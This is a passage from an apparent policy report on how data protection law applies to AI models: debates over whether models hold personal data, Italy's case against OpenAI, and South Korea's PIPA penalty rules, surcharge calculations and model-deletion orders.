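The argument about fragments is weaker than it seems, because all text in a computer consists of pieces that mean little on their own. The test should be whether the system can put them back in the right order, and a model can do this with passages it has memorised. The Hamburg regulator is right that nobody can reconstruct the whole training set, but a model can still harm someone by revealing their phone number.

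The argument about effort has also become weaker. Nasr and colleagues had already extracted thousands of passages for a modest sum, and two of the four models that Ahmed and colleagues tested reproduced most of a novel with their safeguards intact. The argument still holds to some extent for private individuals, because none of these experiments showed that a stranger could choose an ordinary person and obtain their details.

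The law firm VISCHER replied within days, in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), that whether a model contains personal data depends on who uses it. The test is whether the people who write the prompts and see the outputs could identify someone. A model that runs on a secure server and only summarises weather reports might therefore contain no personal data for its operator, but the same model might contain personal data if it were open to the public. A September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice offers some support. The court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because that depends on whether the holder can identify the people.

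Another German regulator, in Baden-Württemberg, gave providers more of the responsibility. In October 2024 it advised them to assess whether a system's output could reveal personal data to third parties, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so regulators must examine each model. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

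The Board also disagreed with Hamburg about models trained unlawfully. If personal data remains in the model, the unlawful training may make its later use unlawful, and a company that acquires the model should check how its developer trained it. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation.

In July 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), consulted the public on the question and noted that models can reproduce personal information word for word. The industry association Bitkom (2025) replied that models are not databases and that training is meant to capture patterns. The digital policy association D64 (2025) argued that the law should treat models as processing personal data because providers cannot verifiably show that their models do not identify people. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, by Bortnikov and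 Gosten (2026) of the commissioner's staff, describes the personal content as abstract and invisible inside the model but still extractable.

Germany's regulators have also asked for new law. Their joint body, the Datenschutzkonferenz, included the use of data memorised in AI models in a list of matters that may need new legal grounds. The request would make little sense if Hamburg were right that models contain no such data.

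Courts have so far considered the question mainly in copyright cases, and they disagree. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised German song lyrics. A week earlier, the English High Court had ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store its training pictures. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data, though the Munich judgment is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view that a model stores no text.

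The EDPB's test fits the experimental results better than a single answer for all models, because a small model trained with differential privacy is less likely to reveal its training data than a model that reproduces novels. The test is harder to apply, though, because "insignificant" has no numerical threshold and a provider cannot test every possible query. D64's proposal would at least settle who loses when the evidence is unclear.

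### Italy and OpenAI

The ChatGPT bug that led to OpenAI's small fine in South Korea also prompted Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, to open an investigation that went well beyond the bug. On 30 March 2023 the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions.

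OpenAI had to explain its training to users and non-users and let both object to it. It had to offer a way to correct false statements about people, or delete the data if correction was technically impossible. It could no longer use its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and had to choose consent or legitimate interest instead. The other conditions included age checks and a public information campaign. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and restored the service.

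The final decision came on 2 November 2024. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the fine of 15 million euros, about 1.6 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in 2023, consisted of:

- 9 million euros for launching ChatGPT without a documented lawful basis for training, with poor privacy information and no age checks
- 5.68 million euros for not running the information campaign as ordered
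- 320,000 euros for not reporting the March 2023 leak to the Garante

OpenAI had told the Irish regulator about the leak within 72 hours, but it had no Irish company at the time, so it should have told the regulator in every affected country. The Garante considered this violation minor. The leak affected up to 440 people in Italy.

In examining the lawful basis, the Garante noted that OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 but did not finish the first draft of its legitimate interest assessment until 24 February 2023. OpenAI argued that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans had discovered the service. The Garante replied that a company offers a free online service to Europeans from the day it makes it available worldwide, whether or not it expects the service to succeed.

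The Garante considered the training data when it judged the violations serious. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, but OpenAI might also have collected information about anyone in the country who appeared on a public web page. Non-users had no way to object until the Garante intervened. OpenAI said it had published research papers about its training data since 2019, but the Garante saw no reason to expect ordinary people to have read them.

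OpenAI described its models much as Hamburg did. It told the Garante that ChatGPT is not a database, and that information no longer exists in material form once OpenAI has split it into tokens. When someone asked for deletion, the company kept their information out of ChatGPT's answers and future training, but any trace in the existing model remained.

OpenAI went to court in Rome, and in March 2025 the court suspended payment on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full sum. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost the power to make it when Ireland's regulator became the lead authority on 15 February 2024. The Garante had lawfully opened its sanction procedure a few weeks earlier but should then have passed the case to Ireland.

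The Garante had sent Ireland only the violations it considered still under way and kept those it considered finished. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction, which would also require a court to examine the violations before deciding who could rule on them. As a result, the judgment does not address whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training.

Critics think the judgment leaves a gap. *Establish, Then Escape?* points out that the judge did not explain how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If Ireland cannot, a company could avoid punishment by launching without a European office, breaking the rules, and then opening an office before any regulator reaches a decision. The article gives the example of DeepSeek, which about a dozen European regulators are investigating separately. A DeepSeek office in one EU country could end all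 those cases. The concern is serious, but nobody has tested whether Ireland would lack the power. The rule also protects companies from conflicting decisions about the same conduct.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarized the enforcement record as one fine and "zero survivors". That count omits the Garante's 2025 fine of 5 million euros against Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika. The Garante does not appear to have announced an appeal against the Rome judgment.

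### Legitimate interest as a ground for training

The Garante never decided whether legitimate interest can justify training on personal data and left that question to Ireland. In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB accepted that it can, if the company passes three tests. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and people's rights must not outweigh the interest. The last test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, so the author of a public blog is in a different position from someone who uploaded messages to an app about relationships.

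In May 2025 a German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court refused. In a preliminary assessment, it accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis for the training, noting that Meta had announced its plans and let users object. Requiring consent would give people more control, but a company cannot realistically ask everyone named on the web. If the law required consent, most large models would probably be unlawful in Europe.

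People can use a right to object only if they know about it. Meta notified Facebook users, but someone whose photograph or illness appears in a friend's public post may have no account and receive no notice.

### South Korea's current rules

South Korea's general position on training data is now fairly close to the European one. In July 2024 the PIPC published guidance accepting legitimate interest as a legal ground for training on public web data, with a balancing test similar to the EDPB's. In August 2025 it published a guide to personal information in generative AI, which covers everything from choosing a purpose to running the finished system. The table shows the main grounds.

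| Information used | Possible ground for training | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Legitimate interest | The company's interest must clearly outweigh people's rights |
| Users' own chats | The original purpose or one reasonably related to it, otherwise a new ground such as consent | Users must be able to expect the use |
| Pseudonymised records | Statistics, scientific research or archiving in the public interest | Nobody may try to identify the people |
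| Original records, from 9 March 2027 | The new exception for AI development | The PIPC must approve the project |

The line between a related purpose and a new one matters most for chatbots. A company that uses its customers' chats to correct errors in the same chatbot can reasonably claim that the purposes are related. Scatter Lab went much further when it used messages from a service that analysed relationships to build a companion chatbot for strangers. Training a provider's next general model on users' chats falls between these cases. It is easier to accept if the provider tells users beforehand and lets them refuse, which DeepSeek did not do at first.

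The PIPC also expects developers to deal with memorisation. After inspecting OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Naver and Wrtn, it warned in March 2024 that web data used for training could contain resident registration numbers, South Korea's national ID numbers. It recommended that developers remove such identifiers before training, and that companies tell users clearly if human reviewers may read their chats. Its December 2024 guidance on AI privacy lists memorisation among the risks to assess.

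Article 30 of PIPA requires a privacy policy to state the purposes of processing, what information the company collects, how long the company keeps it, and how people can exercise their rights. PIPA has no separate article on what the policy must say about training. A chatbot company that trains on prompts should therefore name training as a purpose under Article 30. It should also say whether this covers uploaded files, how long it keeps the training copies, and how to opt out.

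"Improving our services" is probably too vague a description of AI training. The PIPC had already rejected "new service development" as consent in the Scatter Lab case. The Garante made a similar point about OpenAI's 2023 policy, since readers would not guess from such a common phrase that the company was training models on their conversations.

In July 2026 the PIPC told President Lee Jae-myung that it would examine about 300 popular apps for manipulative design, including consent obtained through unclear wording, according to ZDNet Korea. It also plans to publish guidance on AI agents.

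### The exception for original data

Companies that develop AI for self-driving cars and robots have asked for looser rules on training data. Developers can pseudonymise street footage by blurring faces, but this hides whether a pedestrian has noticed the car. At a meeting with the PIPC in January 2026, industry representatives said that global competition was growing and asked for quick legislation and guidance.

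The new exception allows companies to train AI on original personal information, without pseudonymising it first, if the AI serves a public or social purpose. A company applies to the PIPC, which inspects the site and assesses the risks. An expert committee and the PIPC then consider the application and vote on it. The PIPC can set safeguards for each project and continues to monitor projects after approval. A committee of the National Assembly approved the provision on 14 May 2026.

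Under this procedure, a regulator examines the plan before training starts, which did not happen for Scatter Lab's users. Pedestrians cannot meaningfully consent to a passing camera anyway. But the exception replaces the individual's choice with the PIPC's judgement, and a leak of original footage would expose recognisable people, unlike a leak of blurred footage. A model trained on original records could also memorise and reproduce them.

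The exception's scope will depend largely on how the PIPC interprets a public or social purpose. Safer cars are an easy case, but a commercial companion chatbot like Iruda would be hard to defend. A company that wants to train a general chatbot on original conversations could argue that millions of people use it for education or medical questions. If the PIPC accepted that argument, the exception could cover most of the industry.

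## What penalties regulators impose

In a single decision on 29 June 2026, the PIPC imposed a penalty surcharge of about 54 billion won on the mobile carrier KT, ordered it to fix its network security and privacy management, told it to publish the decision on its website, and recommended that it extend its security certification to its telephone network (PIPC, 2026). Regulators often combine penalties like this. The mildest require little more than paperwork, while the most severe can take a company's product off the market.

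### Recommendations, orders and fines

An improvement recommendation is the mildest measure, because it carries no penalty, and a warning is similarly light. In August 2026 the PIPC (2026) warned ATOZ, a contractor that had built an events website for the mobile carrier SK Telecom. ATOZ had left the site's administrator page open to search engines, which exposed the names and phone numbers of 1,140 people. SK Telecom, the data controller, received a corrective order and a fine of 3.6 million won for not reporting the leak or notifying the people affected in time.

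Corrective orders are binding, and Ko and colleagues find that the PIPC increasingly uses them to change how companies are run. After SK Telecom's much larger leak of 2025, for example, the PIPC concluded that the company's privacy officer had authority over only some of its IT services, and ordered SK Telecom to extend that authority to the whole telephone network. An order carries no financial penalty itself, but since September 2026 a company that ignores an order and leaks data as a result can face the highest surcharges. The PIPC's proposed levy on uncooperative companies would also apply to those that do not carry out an order.

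The PIPC can publish its sanctions and make the company publish them too, under Article 66 of PIPA (KLRI's *Personal Information Protection Act*). Publication may hurt an AI company that sells to large businesses more than a small fine would, since its customers' security staff will read the announcement.

The PIPC sets administrative fines by taking a preset sum for each type of violation and adjusting it for factors such as severity, duration and motive, according to Chambers. These fines are often far below the 30 million won maximum. The PIPC fined GS Retail, which runs convenience stores and a shopping site, 3 million won for failing to report on time that a leak had affected a further 1,599 people. OpenAI's 2023 fine of 3.6 million won for late reporting was therefore ordinary.

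### How South Korea calculates a surcharge

*보험회사의 개인정보보호법 위반 과징금 관련 시사점과 대응방안* (김소연 and 이창윤, 2025) describes how the PIPC calculates a penalty. The PIPC starts with the company's total revenue (last year's or the three-year average, whichever is higher), subtracts any revenue unrelated to the violation, and multiplies the rest by a percentage that rises with the gravity of the violation. It adjusts this base amount twice and then decides on the final penalty, which may be zero.

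Under the government decree reproduced in Prighter's *Criteria for Calculation of Penalty Surcharges*, revenue counts as unrelated if it comes from goods and services that involve no personal information, or from those that the PIPC accepts the violation did not affect, even indirectly. An AI company that also sells computer chips could probably subtract the chip sales. It would have more trouble subtracting API sales after a leak from its chatbot, particularly if both ran on the same systems. A foreign company might argue that its sales outside South Korea are unrelated, but the decree does not mention sales abroad.

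Under the rules in force since 11 September, the base amount of a penalty rises by 20 per cent for a company with one earlier violation, 40 per cent for two and 80 per cent for three or more, according to Financial News. The previous increases were 15 per cent for one and 30 per cent for two or more. A company that misses the reporting deadline and also does nothing to limit the harm can pay up to 30 per cent more.

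Investment in protection can reduce the base amount by up to 40 per cent. The PIPC considers how much the company has invested in staff, budget and equipment and for how long, how seriously its management takes privacy, and any measures beyond the legal minimum. Shin & Kim's *PIPC Announces “Transition Plan toward a Prevention-Focused Personal Information Management System”* (2026) lists examples from the PIPC's plans, such as spending a larger share on security than the industry average (6 per cent for information and communications companies) and running a programme through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities. Anthropic could therefore cite the programme that Cathedral joined as a reason for a lower penalty.

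A company that acted intentionally or with gross negligence cannot receive this reduction. Asia Business Daily's *Stronger Fines for Personal Data Leaks Start Tomorrow... Higher Sales Standards Applied* reports that since May the PIPC has also been able, in serious cases, to refuse some or all reductions, including those for cooperating with investigators.

The PIPC can waive the surcharge altogether if the company is insolvent, had good reason to think its conduct was legal, or committed only a minor violation. Criteria from 2021 allowed waivers for leaks of fewer than 100 records and for surcharges of 3 million won or less, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Establishes Sanction Criteria for Minor Violations*. Waivers were not automatic, and the criteria may have changed since.

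### The two ceilings

Since September 2026, the maximum surcharge has been 10 per cent of revenue, instead of the usual 3 per cent, for repeated violations within three years, violations affecting at least 10 million people, and leaks caused by failing to follow a corrective order. According to Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*, by the law firm Lee & Ko, the three years run from an earlier surcharge, so a small administrative fine does not start them. The higher ceiling applies to repeated and very large violations only if the company acted with intent or gross negligence, but the rule on corrective orders has no such condition. If a chatbot company leaks a database because it forgot a PIPC order to restrict access to it, the higher ceiling applies even without gross negligence.

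For companies without revenue, the maximum surcharge is normally two billion won, rising to five billion in the most serious cases. A start-up with a free chatbot and no sales could therefore face a surcharge of up to two billion won, while a rival with annual sales of 10 billion won could face at most 300 million. The ceiling for companies with revenue is a percentage of sales, so it exceeds two billion won only when annual sales pass about 67 billion won.

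The PIPC can set a surcharge well below the maximum, and its largest so far was less than half of what it could have imposed. In June 2026 it ordered the online retailer Coupang to pay 624.7 billion won (409 million US dollars) after a leak that affected about 37.5 million people. The maximum was 1.36 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *"37.5 Million Data Leaked"... Coupang Hit with Record 624.9 Billion Won Fine*. Of the total, 423.6 billion won was for the leak and 201.1 billion was for collecting information without consent, including records of members' activity on other companies' websites and apps (Fortune, 2026).

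The 10 per cent ceiling did not apply to Coupang, because its leak happened before September. Cathedral entered Anthropic's systems four weeks after the new ceiling took effect, but none of the three situations seems to fit Anthropic's case. That leak affected far fewer than 10 million people, and Anthropic does not appear to have received an earlier surcharge or corrective order in South Korea.

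### Three leaks at an invented company

If a Korean chatbot company had revenue of 500 billion won last year and averaged 350 billion over three years, the PIPC would start from the 500 billion. If it accepted that 100 billion of this came from selling office equipment, which involves no personal information, it would base the fine on the remaining 400 billion. The ordinary ceiling on the fine would then be 12 billion won, and the higher ceiling 40 billion.

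Suppose a hacker uses a previously unknown flaw to copy the contact details on 100 accounts. The company had taken every security measure that PIPA requires, so it owes no surcharge. However, it reports the leak to the PIPC and notifies the customers a week after the 72-hour deadline. The maximum fine is 30 million won for each of the two missed deadlines, but past cases suggest 3 or 4 million each. The total would be about 7 million won, less than ten minutes of the company's revenue.

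Suppose the company lets anyone on the internet try to log in to its administrator page, and a hacker gets in and copies the records of 50,000 users. The PIPC can impose a surcharge because the company has not taken the required security measures. Assuming the PIPC sets the rate for this violation at 1 per cent, the base amount is 4 billion won. For comparison, Coupang's surcharge for its leak came to about 0.9 per cent of its revenue after adjustments.

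The company's record can then change the 4 billion surcharge substantially. Heavy investment in protection could cut it to 2.4 billion. Reporting late and not warning users could raise it from 4 billion to 5.2 billion, and one earlier violation would raise it to 4.8 billion.

Suppose an intruder copies the chats of 12 million users from a company's database that has no password. If the PIPC finds ordinary negligence, it can fine the company up to 12 billion won, or 1,000 won per user. If the company's engineers had warned managers about the database three times and the managers had done nothing, the PIPC could find gross negligence. The maximum fine would then rise to 40 billion won, about 3,300 won per user, and the company would lose any reduction for its investments.

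Under the draft decree that Shin & Kim summarised in June, the PIPC first judges how serious the violation is, then raises the base amount based on the circumstances and the number of people affected. The surcharge is therefore not automatically 10 per cent, and it could still be well under 40 billion.

The number of people affected matters most near the threshold of 10 million. If the same grossly negligent company had leaked the chats of 9.9 million users, its maximum penalty would normally have stayed at 12 billion won. Companies near the threshold will have reason to dispute the count, and it is difficult to count the people affected by leaked chats. In Coupang's case, the PIPC counted at least 4.33 million non-members whose phone numbers appeared in members' delivery addresses. If the PIPC also counted the friends, patients and colleagues named in leaked chats, a chatbot with 8 million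 users could pass 10 million.

### Why Kakao paid 15.1 billion won

In May 2024 the PIPC imposed a surcharge of 15.1 billion won on Kakao, which runs KakaoTalk. Users of its open chat rooms can take part under a temporary ID, which is linked to a serial number that Kakao said was private. Kakao had not encrypted some of these numbers for rooms created before August 2020. Hackers obtained them through a weakness in the function for adding contacts and used them to find users' real names and phone numbers, according to *Kakao fined $11.1 million for 2023 data breach* (김, 2024). The PIPC confirmed that hackers had accessed the information of at least 65,710 users and that someone had sold details of 696.

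OpenAI's penalty in 2023 was much smaller than Kakao's because the PIPC found no fault with OpenAI's security. The number of people affected does not explain the difference. Kakao had not acted even though developers had discussed the methods used against it on public forums. It therefore owed a surcharge for weak protection as well as a fine of 7.8 million won, while OpenAI owed only a fine for its late report.

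Timing may also have affected the penalties. The PIPC ruled on OpenAI in July 2023, two months before an amendment raised the limits on surcharges. Chung, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the Kakao penalty in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* as one the PIPC imposed under the amended law.

The small amounts that other AI companies have paid in South Korea do not show that the PIPC is lenient towards them. DeepSeek accepted the PIPC's corrections after an inspection that was not about a leak. Scatter Lab was a start-up, so a percentage of its revenue was a small sum. The PIPC has not yet found that a large AI company leaked personal information through poor security, and it has to decide whether Anthropic did.

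Kakao denied leaking personal information. It argued that the serial numbers and temporary IDs do not identify anyone by themselves, that the law did not require it to encrypt them, and that the PIPC should not treat hackers' crimes as the company's negligence. The Seoul Administrative Court upheld the surcharge in January 2026 (Song, *Seoul court upholds fine on Kakao over data leak*). The ruling makes it harder for an AI company whose logs contain account numbers instead of names to argue the same.

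### Revenue and harm

The table gives surcharges for leaks, with a calculation of the amount for each person affected.

| Company | Decision | People affected | Surcharge (won) | Per person (won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupang, for the leak only | June 2026 | About 37.5 million | 423.6 billion | 11,300 |
| SK Telecom | August 2025 | Over 23 million | About 135 billion | Under 5,900 |
| GS Retail | August 2026 | 1.66 million | 12.8 billion | 7,700 |
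| Kakao | May 2024 | At least 65,710 | 15.1 billion | Up to 230,000 |
| KT | June 2026 | 16,647 | 54 billion | 3.2 million |
| NRISE, a dating app company | August 2026 | 736 accounts | 118 million | 161,000 |

KT paid four times as much as GS Retail for a leak that affected one hundredth as many people. Criminals had used KT's leak to make fraudulent payments of about 240 million won, and an intruder had access to its network for almost a year. But company size probably explains much of the difference, because a surcharge is a percentage of revenue. The number of victims affects the surcharge only through how serious the leak is judged to be and, in the worst cases, through the threshold of 10 million victims.

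The Korea Times (2026) reported a debate about whether it is fair to base penalties on revenue. Coupang had to pay more than four times as much as SK Telecom, while the matchmaking company Duo received a far lighter sanction, although it had leaked highly sensitive information. The argument for using revenue is that a penalty has to be large enough for the company to notice. But small companies can also hold very intimate records. A companion chatbot with a million users and sales of 5 billion won would ordinarily face a penalty of at most 150 million won, or 150 won per user, even if every leaked conversation was about the user's sex life. People harmed by such a company would have to rely mainly on claims for damages.

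### European ceilings

The GDPR sets two ceilings on fines. Each is a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous year, whichever is higher.

| Violation | South Korea | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Late report or notice | Fine of up to 30 million won for each | 10 million euros or 2 per cent |
| Leak through weak security | 3 per cent, or 10 per cent in the gravest cases | 10 million euros or 2 per cent; 20 million euros or 4 per cent if the company also broke the GDPR's basic principles |
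| Use without a lawful basis | 3 per cent, or 10 per cent in the gravest cases | 20 million euros or 4 per cent |

A company with revenue of 10 billion euros could in theory pay 200 million euros in Europe for reporting a leak late. In South Korea, the maximum fine for the same delay is about 20,000 US dollars, unless the PIPC also imposes a surcharge. But for the most serious leaks, South Korea's maximum penalty as a percentage of revenue is now two and a half times Europe's highest.

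Small companies also face a higher maximum fine in Europe, because of the fixed sums. A company with revenue of 100 million euros could be fined up to 20 million, a fifth of its revenue, for training on personal data without a lawful basis. In Korea the maximum would be 3 million, or 10 million in the most serious cases. Regulators in both places have to keep penalties in proportion. Article 83 of the GDPR (GDPR-Text), for example, requires each fine to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

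### Suspending a service

A suspension can cost a company more than a surcharge, because the company loses revenue every day the suspension lasts. A surcharge of 3 per cent of annual revenue equals about 11 days of revenue, and one of 10 per cent equals about 36 days. DeepSeek's voluntary suspension in South Korea lasted 72 days but stopped only new downloads. Italy's 2023 order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there completely for about a month.

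The PIPC can also order a company to stop sending personal information abroad and impose a surcharge if the company disobeys. Such an order would amount to a shutdown in South Korea for a chatbot that runs only on servers in the United States, because users' questions must go to those servers to be answered.

A shutdown protects people until a fault is fixed, but it also affects everyone who uses the service lawfully, including businesses that build it into their products. It makes little sense after a leak like Anthropic's, which the company stopped within about two days. A regulator has a better case for a shutdown when the company is still causing the harm, as DeepSeek was when it sent prompts to Volcano.

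### Deleting data and models

The PIPC has gone furthest in a case involving Kakao Pay, one of the ways to pay in Apple's App Store. Apple wanted to know how likely customers were to have enough money in their accounts, so Alipay, the Chinese payments company, scored each customer. To help Alipay build the scoring model, Kakao Pay sent it information about its users three times in 2018, including their scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, their balances, and how often they had recently made payments. It then sent updated information every day from June 2019 to May 2024, covering about 40 million people.

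Kakao Pay had not asked for proper consent. It also sent the records of people with Android phones, although less than a fifth of its users were Apple customers. On 22 January 2025, the PIPC (2025) imposed a surcharge of 5.97 billion won on Kakao Pay, about 150 won per person. Apple had to pay a surcharge of 2.4 billion won and a fine of 2.2 million won because it had not told users that Alipay was processing their information abroad. Alipay paid nothing, but the PIPC ordered it to destroy the model.

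Kakao Pay sued and lost in June 2026. It had argued that it was only passing information to a partner so that Apple could prevent fraudulent payments. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*, the court agreed with the PIPC that Alipay was working for Apple, not Kakao Pay. The transfer therefore counted as providing information to others rather than as delegation. Kakao Pay was considering an appeal.

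The Alipay order follows a practice of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often called "algorithm disgorgement". The FTC used it in the following three cases, none of which involved a large language model. In 2021 it made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete face recognition models developed with users' photos. Everalbum had also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay 1.5 million dollars and destroy any algorithms derived from data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without parental permission. In 2023 the FTC required Amazon's doorbell camera company Ring to delete models derived from videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

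Lee and Swift (2025), in *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case*, see the Korean order as shifting attention from mishandled data to the products that companies build with it. The reasoning is strong in such cases, because if Alipay had only had to delete the records, it could have kept using a model built with them. Min, in an analysis for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that deleting the model removes the asset a developer hopes to sell. Deletion can therefore deter a company whose revenue is too small for a surcharge to matter. If no copies remain, it also prevents strangers from extracting memorised details from the model.

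A general chatbot is a harder case than Alipay's model, which depended entirely on information it should not have had. Suppose a developer trained a language model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 1 billion, or less than 0.01 per cent, came from users' chats that the developer had no right to use. Destroying the model would waste a great deal of lawful work and take the model away from businesses that rely on it. The developer could instead delete the chats from the training data, block the model from repeating them, and leave them out of the next model. However, the old model would still contain whatever it had learned from the chats until it went out of service.

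Whether a regulator orders a model deleted should probably depend on what the unlawful data contributed to it. If a companion chatbot learned its manner from private messages, as Iruda did, its value comes from those messages and deletion is a fair remedy. If a company deliberately used its customers' chats to improve a model, a regulator might order it to delete the version trained on them and allow it to return to an earlier one. The PIPC was milder with DeepSeek, which had trained on users' prompts without an opt-out, and its demands did not cover the trained models.

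Deleting a model abroad is as hard to verify as deleting data, and a smaller model trained on the deleted model's answers may keep much of its ability. If the developer has published the model's files, thousands of people may have copies that no order will remove. Deleting a model also does nothing for people whose records have already leaked from a sales system or a database, since those leaks call for warnings, compensation and better security.

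### The chief executive's responsibility

Since 11 September 2026, Article 30-3 of PIPA has made the chief executive ultimately responsible for protecting personal information and for providing enough qualified staff and money to do so. The privacy officer now reports to the chief executive and the board, and larger companies need the board's approval to appoint or dismiss one. According to Shin & Kim, the approval rule covers companies with annual revenue of at least 180 billion won that hold personal information about a million people, or sensitive or unique identification information about 50,000.

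Commentators disagree somewhat about how personal this responsibility is. *South Korea overhauls PIPA and ties fines to CEO accountability* (Min, 2026) describes it as personal supervisory liability, and *From September, punitive fines of up to 10% of revenue* (Financial News, 2026) reports that chief executives can now be held directly accountable for a leak. However, the company pays the 10 per cent surcharge, and Lee & Ko's summary of the amendment mentions no separate fine for a chief executive who neglects the duty.

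The new article can still affect a chief executive in two ways. Under Article 65, the PIPC can recommend that a company discipline the people responsible for a violation, including its chief executive, and the company must comply. Lee & Ko expect the PIPC to consider how the chief executive and the board acted when it decides whether a company was grossly negligent. In the example of the 12 million chats, a record that the chief executive rejected the engineers' request for money to secure the database could help raise the maximum penalty from 12 billion won to 40 billion.

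Prison is possible mainly for people who misuse information on purpose. Article 71 allows up to five years for giving personal information to a third party without the required consent, or for using it beyond its permitted purpose. This could apply to an executive who knowingly approves training on customers' private messages, but the article does not list leaks caused by weak security.

The duty is harder to enforce against companies abroad. For private ChatGPT users in South Korea, the person responsible would presumably be OpenAI's chief executive in San Francisco, not the head of its Seoul office. The PIPC could recommend discipline, but OpenAI's board would decide whether to impose it.

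## Whether leaks change the law, and the law changes providers

South Korea raised its penalties in 2026 after very large leaks at a mobile carrier and an online retailer. Leaks at AI companies have mostly led to investigations of individual companies. It is harder to tell whether tougher rules make companies more careful, partly because none of the best studies is about AI companies.

### The leaks behind the 2026 amendment

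In 2025 hackers took SIM card data belonging to more than 23 million SK Telecom customers. That November, Coupang announced that about 4,500 customer records had leaked, and nine days later it corrected the figure to about 33.7 million. According to *Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns* (Lee, 2026), the PIPC found that a former employee was able to forge login tokens because Coupang had poorly controlled a signing key.

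The political response was quick. According to 차 (2026), in *쿠팡 개인정보유출 후폭풍…'매출 10%' 징벌적 과징금 도입계기*, President Lee Jae-myung told the PIPC in December 2025 that penalties were so weak that companies routinely broke the rules, and that companies should fear going bankrupt. On 15 December a subcommittee of the National Assembly approved the maximum fine of 10 per cent of revenue (Asia Business Daily's *Up to 10% of Revenue Fine for Personal Data Breaches* (2025)), and the full Assembly passed the amendment on 12 February 2026. A PIPC official told 차 that the leaks at Coupang and other large leaks had given the debate momentum. Chambers likewise attributes the public pressure to leaks at telecommunications, financial and platform companies, and neither account mentions an AI company.

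The leaks explain how quickly the amendment passed better than they explain its content. The bill merged 14 earlier proposals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Assembly adopted Bill amending Personal Information Protection Act (Bill No. 2216765)*. Min traces the bill to Korean regulators' growing view over several years that fines change companies' behaviour only if they are large enough to matter. Some version of the reform might have passed without the Coupang leak, though probably later.

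Another wave of leaks came too late to influence the amendment. Between 30 September and early November 2026, 37 financial companies reported 40 leaks of more than 470,000 records (The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026)). These leaks are also a poor test of the new ceiling, which had been in force for only 19 days when the first one came to light, too little time for most companies to rebuild their security.

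### What AI cases changed

AI cases have had more influence on how regulators treat training data. The PIPC's March 2024 recommendations on removing ID numbers from training data came directly from its inspection of six AI companies. Its August 2023 guidance on AI came about a week after the OpenAI ruling, but the link is weaker, because ChatGPT was spreading so fast that the PIPC would probably have needed such guidance anyway.

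The ChatGPT bug of March 2023 had wider effects in Europe. Although the leak was small, it prompted the Garante to investigate the much larger question of OpenAI's training, and that inquiry led the European regulators to set up their joint task force. The leak did not lead to a new law.

South Korea's one AI-specific change to PIPA, an exception for AI development that the National Assembly passed on 20 August 2026, had a different origin. PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) explains it as a response to developers who wanted better training data sooner. Until then, developers who needed original footage or voice recordings, for example to detect phone scams, had to apply for exemptions lasting two to four years.

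The amendment will permit training uses that the law previously did not, but it also adds safeguards. A company that uses the exception must disclose this in its privacy policy. If it processes sensitive or unique identification information, it must also assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. The PIPC must publish information on how the exception is working. People will therefore learn more about some training uses.

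### Notification laws and identity theft

In 2002, California became the first American state to pass a law requiring companies to tell people about leaks. The last states passed theirs in 2018, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used victims' complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to estimate the effect of US states' disclosure laws. Their statistical model allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes over time. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by leaks by an average of 6.1 per cent. The data is rough because many victims never complain and many do not know how the thief got their details. In one survey the paper cites, 56 per cent of victims did not know.

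Greenwood and Vaaler's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no fall in the number or size of leaks after states passed these laws, and no later fall in the misuse of leaked data. The result on the number of leaks is hard to interpret, because a notification law also reveals leaks that would otherwise go unreported. Suppose companies in a state have 100 leaks a year and disclose 50. If a new law cuts the true number to 70 and makes companies disclose them all, the recorded number rises from 50 to 70. The result on misuse avoids much of this problem, so it is a stronger reason to doubt that the laws work.

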